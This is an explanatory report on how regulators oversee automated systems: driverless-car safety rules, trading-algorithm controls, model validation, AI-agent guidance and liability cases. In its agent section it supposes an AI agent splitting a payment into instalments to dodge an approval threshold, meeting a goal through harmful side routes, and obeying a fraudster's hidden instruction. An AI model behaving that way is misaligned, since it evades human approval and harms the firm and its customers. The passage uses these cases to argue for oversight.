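A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver used in most crash comparisons, and is harder to measure because nobody records crash rates for careful drivers alone. Waymo researchers have tried to address this by simulating a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022, they found that the simulated driver avoided 10 of 16 reconstructed fatal crashes, while Waymo's software avoided 12. That difference is too small to show which is safer, and Waymo built both the simulated driver and the software, but a regulator could run the same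 kind of test with its own scenarios and model driver.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it can't rely on software that keeps learning and modifying itself on the road. Otherwise, the evidence an authority had examined would stop applying to the car as soon as its software changed.

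The forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. Under UN Regulation 185, a national authority approves a vehicle type and other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own cars. American support for it therefore doesn't mean that cars in the United States will need prior government approval. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

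Many details are still unsettled. A follow-up working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, includes how to assess the careful-driver standard and how to treat end-to-end systems, in which one neural network uses sensor data to drive the vehicle.

### What a safety case must contain

The UN rules depend less on tests with a fixed pass mark than on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that they set no single performance figure. The manufacturer has to support its argument with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. A taxi company's argument about school buses might look like this:

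| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | City streets where the taxi may meet a school bus, by day or night |
| Hazard | The taxi passes a stopped bus while a child is crossing |
| Claim | The taxi stops, and waits until the bus's signals are off |
| Argument | It recognises the bus and its signals, obeys the rule, and ignores any remote instruction to pass |
| Evidence | Simulated and staged encounters, including rain, glare and partly hidden buses, plus road data |
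| Monitoring | The company counts every stopped bus its taxis pass and reports violations |

Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that a test score can hide. A reviewer could ask what happens if the remote assistant is wrong, as one was in Austin. The reviewer must also ask what evidence would prove the claim false and whether the company has looked for it.

Besides arguing convincingly that a particular car is safe, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, which sets out who identifies hazards, who can stop a release and how the company responds to incidents. Under the UN rules, an auditor examines that system, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars in service and report problems. Under UN Regulation 185, the national approval authority, or a technical body it appoints, reviews the evidence before approval. In Britain, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise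 the car. American federal law doesn't require manufacturers to submit this evidence, so any reviewer there usually works for the company or at its invitation.

A safety case can become paperwork that confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser had signed off the work without reading it properly. Anyone reviewing the safety case for a driverless car needs access to the raw data, enough time and expertise to question it, and the power to refuse approval.

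### Does the EU AI Act require a human?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require them to approve every decision, and it lets the form of oversight vary with the system's risk, autonomy and use.

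Article 14 has little direct force over aircraft and cars because the Act leaves their safety mainly to existing transport law. Article 108 instead amends the EU's aviation law so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for road vehicles. According to its consultation page, EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal to respond to those requirements in the areas that Article 108 covers.

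The Commission must therefore consider human oversight, but it can decide that a remote team able to stop the fleet counts as oversight of a taxi. A regulator couldn't use Article 14 alone to require a driver in every car.

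## What do financial regulators require in place of human approval?

Financial regulators let trading algorithms send orders without a person approving each one, but they require firms to test each algorithm, limit its orders automatically and be able to stop it immediately. Regulators have begun to recommend that a person approve the riskiest actions of AI agents, which can do much more than place orders.

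The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard usually called RTS 6. Britain kept the standard in its own law after leaving the EU. The main American rule is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers that send orders to exchanges.

Having a person approve every order doesn't exempt a firm from the European controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader authorises each order but a computer chose its price, quantity or timing.

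### One order and its controls

Suppose a fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares at about €20 each. The broker's algorithm splits this €10 million "parent" order into 500 "child" orders of 1,000 shares.

The broker must test the algorithm before using it. Conformance tests check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. Stress tests check that the broker's systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. RTS 6 also requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise the algorithm's release, so a person approves the algorithm once instead of approving 500 child orders.

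The broker must test again after any material change, which ESMA says can include a new data feed, a new market or a retrained machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up. If staff increased an algorithm's typical order size by 1% every week, it would be 68% larger after a year, though each change would have looked minor.

Several further controls apply once the algorithm is running.

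| Control | What it can stop | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A bid of €200 instead of €20 | Software rejects the order |
| Maximum order value | An order for €100 million, after someone types an extra zero | Software rejects the order |
| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares, even if they are cheap | Software rejects the order |
| Message limit | A flood of orders and cancellations from a faulty program | Software blocks further messages |
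| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | Software disables the strategy until a designated person restarts it |
| Real-time monitoring | Unusual trading that no limit covers | Software raises an alert and people decide what to do |
| Kill function | All of the firm's unexecuted orders | Usually a person, though a firm can automate it |
| Trading halt | Extreme price moves in a share or the whole market | Mostly the exchange's software |

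The limits in the first four rows are hard blocks. ESMA doesn't accept a limit as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even with a colleague's consent. Traders must not split an order to get round the limit, and changing the limit requires a review that involves the risk and compliance departments.

Soft blocks, which only warn the trader, are optional but strongly recommended. ESMA suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Its guidance on these controls followed a 2024 review that regulators began because of the 2022 crash in Nordic shares. In the same year as the crash, a Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings without reading most of them. Having to retype the order might have made that trader notice the mistake, but people can also retype an order without noticing what is wrong with it.

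ESMA expects firms to limit both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent. If firms limited only child orders, a parent order mistakenly entered for 5 million shares would get through, because the algorithm would split it into 5,000 child orders of an ordinary size.

RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that a hard block has stopped, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. This is a human check in the strict sense, but few orders need it, so the people involved have time to examine each one.

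The controls work only if firms choose sensible limits. A limit fails to stop bad orders if it is too high, but staff may treat it as a nuisance if it is so low that it blocks many good ones. ESMA expects firms to base their limits on data and to record how often each control is triggered.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must both monitor trading as it happens. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent, and it doubts that an IT department has enough authority to challenge a trader. Under RTS 6, alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.

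If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the firm must be able to use its kill function to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, so if the broker uses it when the algorithm is halfway through the purchase, the fund will still own 250,000 shares.

Exchanges provide the last control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. These halts protect the market more than the firm, which can lose all its capital without share prices falling far enough to trigger one.

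### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the loss began with new code for the router that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

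In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of each parent order it had traded. Afterward, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, because nobody expected to use it.

In the days before 1 August, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. When the market opened, customers' orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete.

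Starting at about 8 am, an hour and a half before trading opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the router kept sending orders. They had no clear procedure for such an emergency. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

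While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have stopped almost nothing. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total position in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so enforcing that limit automatically could have stopped the trading almost at once. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control, and staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limit or raise an alert.

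Human checks are much more useful on a new installation than on millions of orders. A person could not have reacted fast enough to prevent a large loss at Knight. Even if someone had stopped the router after one minute, the firm would have had roughly $150 million of unwanted positions at the average rate. But a second technician would have had time to check the eighth server before trading began.

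The market access rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with an erroneous price or size. Brokers must manage these controls directly, review them regularly and have their chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Before the rule, some brokers let clients send orders straight to exchanges without checking them.

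The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. It also found that the firm had not linked its capital limits to automatic blocks, had inadequate procedures for installing code and responding to emergencies, and had not reviewed its controls properly. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule. RTS 6's execution throttle and ESMA's check on the total of child orders could each stop a loop like Power Peg if a firm applies them to all its software, including functions it thinks it no longer uses.

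### How well firms follow the rules

A 2024 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices varied and weren't always robust. In August 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of firms that trade with their own money. It found that some firms had gaps in their records and annual self-assessments, and that some compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people running them. Some firms' systems for detecting market abuse had not kept up with the growth of their trading.

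RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. A compliance officer who can't follow an explanation of the algorithm has to rely on the developer's judgment, so the review isn't independent. ESMA concludes that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That could be difficult for a firm whose neural network predicts prices from thousands of inputs.

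RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA applies the standard's existing requirements to AI trading systems. ESMA wants national regulators to check whether firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments. According to ESMA, the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, so the Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems doesn't apply. The EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

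ESMA notes that some firms use AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no human intervention. It expects firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. A hard block can stop an oversized order even if nobody understands why the AI produced the signal behind it, but not a long series of bad trades that all stay within the limits.

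### Independent validation of models

Banks also use models that don't place orders, such as those that estimate how much a portfolio could lose. The main safeguard for these is validation, which means having people who didn't build the model, and don't benefit from its approval, test whether it works. American regulators set out this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Validators examine whether the model's theory and data suit its purpose, monitor whether it keeps working as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened.

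Suppose a model predicts that a bank will lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should lose more than that on two or three days. Under the international Basel rules, five or more such days raise doubts about the model, and ten or more lead regulators to presume that it is wrong. If the model is accurate, the bank still has about an 11% chance of five or more such days, but only about a 0.03% chance of ten or more.

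Validation can fail if the reviewers are rushed or miss how the bank uses the model. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model for a team in London that traded credit derivatives. Staff ran the model in spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices seem about half as volatile as they were. The new model roughly halved the team's reported risk while its positions were growing, which made its trades look safer. Those trades eventually lost the bank more than $6 billion.

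In April 2026, American banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version keeps independent validation but doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. Agents are also harder to validate than risk models. A risk model produces a number that the bank can compare with its actual losses, whereas an agent might choose among hundreds of actions, often with no single correct choice.

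### When should an AI agent ask for approval?

Financial firms have begun to adopt AI agents quickly. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, although more than half of those were only running pilots.

A conventional trading algorithm can do only a few things, such as buy, sell or cancel, so limits on price, quantity and total position can prevent much of the harm it could cause. An AI agent with access to a bank's software might also move money, change a customer's record or write to a client. No single number measures the danger of all these actions, and engineers can't write a hard block for every harmful combination of them.

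An agent may also pursue its goal in a way nobody intended. If a bank told an agent to keep an account's balance above €1 million, the agent might do so by delaying payments to suppliers or arranging an expensive loan. A person asked to approve the loan could easily see that it was a bad idea, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

Human approval is also more practical for many of an agent's actions than for a market maker's quotes. A quote can become outdated in a fraction of a second, but a payment to a supplier can often wait an hour, so holding the payment is a safe fallback.

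In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, proposed that firms require approval for high-risk actions, steps outside an AI agent's original task and transactions above a certain value. Its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggested that firms could also prevent agents from using payment systems directly, give them access only to the tools they need and keep a record of the steps they take.

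The FSB published its final, non-binding guidance on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that more intensive oversight will be "critical" in higher-risk uses. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

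The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The comparison was misleading because an employee who does one task well will usually handle a similar one sensibly, but an agent might process 1,000 invoices correctly and then follow an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in the next. A bank can also run hundreds of copies of the same agent, which might all make the same mistake.

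According to the final guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's actions and capabilities can change if it gains access to new tools or receives new prompts. A bank that had tested an agent only for reading invoices would need to test it again before letting it pay them, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

Rules that trigger human approval can overload reviewers, much as the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote assistants. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, checking 5% takes about four hours, but checking 20% takes almost 17. The FSB recognises in its draft that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI. The Asian Banker attributes this approach to the limits of human review at scale in *Financial Stability Board points banks towards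 AI monitoring AI*.

A threshold based only on each transaction's value is also easy to avoid. If payments above €10,000 need approval, an agent could pay a €90,000 bill in ten instalments of €9,000, perhaps because waiting for approval would delay its task. Firms could solve this by applying the threshold to the total paid to one recipient over a period, much as ESMA requires limits on the total of an algorithm's child orders.

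The FSB's draft suggested investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, since they may be rubber-stamping. But a high approval rate doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer of a reliable agent will also approve nearly everything. A bank would learn more by testing whether reviewers catch known errors.

### The British and American approaches

The FCA's guidance of 24 November 2026 covers AI agents that initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create and how to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the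 agent.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for AI agents acting for their customers. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and whether to accept its payment instructions. A customer's approval may therefore be as important as the bank's. For example, if a customer allows an agent to renew their car insurance, the bank needs to know whether that permission covers a policy costing twice as much as the old one.

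CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports the FCA's warning that technology companies may also need authorisation if their agents provide regulated services such as payments or financial advice. The warning came on the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain.

In October, the FCA published examples of good and bad practice. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them, so when problems arose, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge the tool's decisions. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA wants firms to make human oversight meaningful "rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise", but doesn't plan new rules.

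The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures trading, has also relied on broad rules. In 2020 it abandoned a detailed proposal on automated trading and instead required exchanges to adopt rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption. In December 2024 its staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI. Such broad rules can cover new kinds of agent, but firms have to decide which actions need a person's approval.

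Better records of AI agents' mistakes would help regulators decide what to require. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If firms also report whether a person, an automatic block or luck prevented harm, regulators could begin to compare how well human approval and automatic controls work.

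## Who answers for a decision that no person checked?

When an automated decision hurts someone, the company that built or ran the machine usually pays, and courts or regulators may also punish a person who neglected a duty. Liability seldom depends on anyone having approved the decision. One argument for having a person approve it anyway, even if they catch no mistakes, is that somebody can then answer for it.

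If a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian while turning, insurance can compensate her family, but they may also want somebody to explain the decision, apologise and accept the blame. If a person had approved the turn, the family would know whom to ask, and that person might have been more careful knowing they could have to answer for it. But a reviewer who can't tell a safe turn from a dangerous one can't explain the decision and had no real chance to prevent the death.

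### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the traditional view that people are responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. A crane's maker answers for a badly designed brake, and its operator answers for overloading the crane. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming them would then be unjust, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

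Responsibility is easier to assign for a car whose software changes only when the company releases a new version than for a machine that keeps learning in use, because engineers can test each version before release. They still can't predict every decision the car will make.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for creating a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A zookeeper can't predict when a tiger will attack, but in many countries the keeper must still pay for the injury. A company that puts a learned system on the road knows the system will make some mistakes. Even if nobody approves each turn, the company can answer for how well it tested the system and where it let the cars drive, and a manager can answer for approving a release despite bad test results.

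Many countries make manufacturers compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The victim usually has to prove the defect, which is hard with a neural network. A new EU directive lets courts presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

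Blame is harder to assign than compensation. If a company tested its car thoroughly and the car still killed someone through an error that no sensible test would have found, the company could pay compensation, but nobody would deserve punishment. The same is true when a healthy driver has a first seizure at the wheel and kills someone. People don't usually respond to such deaths by demanding a second driver in every car so that someone can be blamed.

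### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

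A system can meet both conditions without anyone approving its individual decisions, and approval doesn't guarantee that it meets either one. When a remote assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo taxi to pass a school bus in Austin, the approval made the car less responsive to the reason for stopping, which was to protect children. Knight Capital's router failed the tracing condition because apparently nobody at the firm understood that the new code could restart an abandoned program.

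The two conditions are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A trading algorithm may respond perfectly to its owner's wish for profit but not to everyone else's interest in a stable market. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before engineers can test whether the system responds to those reasons.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples was Air France flight 447, whose pilots received much of the blame although the automation had helped to create their difficulties. A company that adds a reviewer mainly to have someone accountable may be putting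 that person in the same position.

### The people who were supposed to watch

Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, with negligent homicide. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on a different phone. They also argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

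Uber settled with Herzberg's family but faced no criminal charge. In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, Wamsley (2019) reports that a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the corporation, though the government could still have pursued individual managers or employees. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, cautioned that the decision did not exonerate Uber.

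Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she was partly to blame, but Uber's managers could probably have prevented it too. The NTSB traced the company's failings, including its neglect of automation complacency, to an "inadequate safety culture". The managers couldn't have known which operator would look away or when, but they could have expected that one eventually would, and they had months to prepare. Elish's warning fits the way prosecutors divided the blame, because only the person closest to the crash received a criminal sentence.

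In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

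In August 2025, the jurors found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that they set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he does not have to pay his share of the compensation.

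McGee could have prevented the crash by keeping his eyes on the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could also have prevented it by keeping Autopilot off roads it was not designed for and by monitoring drivers' attention better. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury accepted both arguments. Tesla says that no car available in 2019 would have avoided the collision, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have paid more attention, or he might still have reached for the phone.

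Before awarding punitive damages, the jury had to consider whether Tesla showed gross negligence, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) describes as a conscious disregard for people's lives, safety or rights. The $200 million punitive award is 82% of what Tesla owes but about 0.02% of the company's value at the time, which was roughly $1 trillion.

In February 2026, a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness for the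 crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The verdict helps drivers who supervise such systems less than it helps bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would recover no damages, so the driver or their family would bear the whole loss even if the car's design was partly at fault.

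### Immunity in British self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes the driver's criminal liability for how an approved car drives itself. The law calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, that person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They must still insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts.

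The company responsible for the car's driving takes on part of the driver's responsibility. Regulators will be able to fine it or withdraw the car's authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives them false safety information. A 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate anyone hurt when an insured car is driving itself, so a victim doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

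The Act doesn't punish a user-in-charge for failing to watch a car that the government has approved to drive unwatched, even though an attentive one might sometimes prevent a crash. A death that might send a human driver to prison could instead lead to a fine for a company. Some families will find that inadequate, though it would hardly be fairer to imprison a passenger who had no duty to watch the road.

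When the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, it must allow time for this. The immunity ends when that time runs out, and the person has a driver's legal responsibilities again. This could create a new crumple zone, because someone who has been reading may not have enough time to understand the traffic and could then answer for a crash they had little chance of avoiding. The full scheme is not yet in force, so courts have not dealt with such a case.

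### The captain's authority

American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and give that pilot final authority over it. That responsibility is reasonable even for an automatic landing, because the pilot can decide not to begin the approach or can break it off.

The captains of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had the same legal authority, but little real control over MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. Boeing could have prevented the crashes by designing MCAS differently. In 2021, it faced a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The following year, a jury acquitted the only employee charged, a former chief technical pilot.

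Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must pay proven losses of up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death in an accident, even if neither the captain nor anyone else was negligent. To avoid paying more, the airline must prove that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulation assigns responsibility to named people before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager is accountable for a defined area of the firm. Regulators can punish the manager if the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in the job. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior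 managers to perform every activity themselves.

In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers then lost access to their accounts. The bank paid compensation and a £48.65 million fine. In 2023, regulators fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not properly checked that the supplier was ready. He could have demanded better evidence before the move without inspecting every record.

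An FCA official told Reuters in 2025 that the agency would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). In its guidance of November 2026, the FCA tells senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their areas. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FCA can impose fines, ban people from working in regulated roles and prosecute. A manager who buys an agent from another company may be unable to inspect the model, but can still limit the payments the agent makes or refuse to use it.

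What counts as a reasonable step is less clear for an AI agent than for a computer migration. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the accountability and assurance the FCA expects, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Without examples of how much testing is enough, a cautious manager may add human approvals simply to have a record of acting.

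### Can directors rely on a machine that outperforms specialists?

Company directors face a similar question when they let a machine do specialists' work. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, law professor Fagan (2026) imagines a company whose tax software reads changes in the law and updates its own advice. The board may have to decide whether human tax specialists should check those updates. Fagan argues that if the software is truly independent and better than the specialists, directors could probably fulfil their duties without that check. They would only have to ensure that the software stayed better, perhaps by confirming that it was up to date.

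He compares this with accountants, whom nobody expects to redo a calculator's sums by hand. He also argues that directors should be free to rely on software as they rely on employees, if they have good-faith reasons to trust it. He accepts that human oversight remains essential wherever people are still better than machines or competitive with them, including at monitoring.

Fagan's argument against checking every result is sound if the software is better than the experts, since experts who overrule a more accurate formula tend to make the result worse. But confirming that the software is up to date is not enough, because an update can introduce a fault. Software that misreads one new rule could put the same mistake in every customer's tax return, whereas specialists working separately will make different mistakes. A board would have more reason to trust the software if independent specialists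 regularly tested it on a sample of difficult returns, especially after the law changed.

Fagan cites Katja Langenbucher, a legal scholar who argues that boards must keep some discretion to overrule an AI. The two positions are compatible because directors can keep the power to suspend the software without reviewing each tax return. They would need that power if, for example, customers began reporting the same error. A customer who received bad advice could still claim against the company even if its directors had met their duties.

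American courts already expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about safety problems, and that it had failed to treat the first crash as a warning. They did not claim that the directors should have checked MCAS themselves. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle the case.
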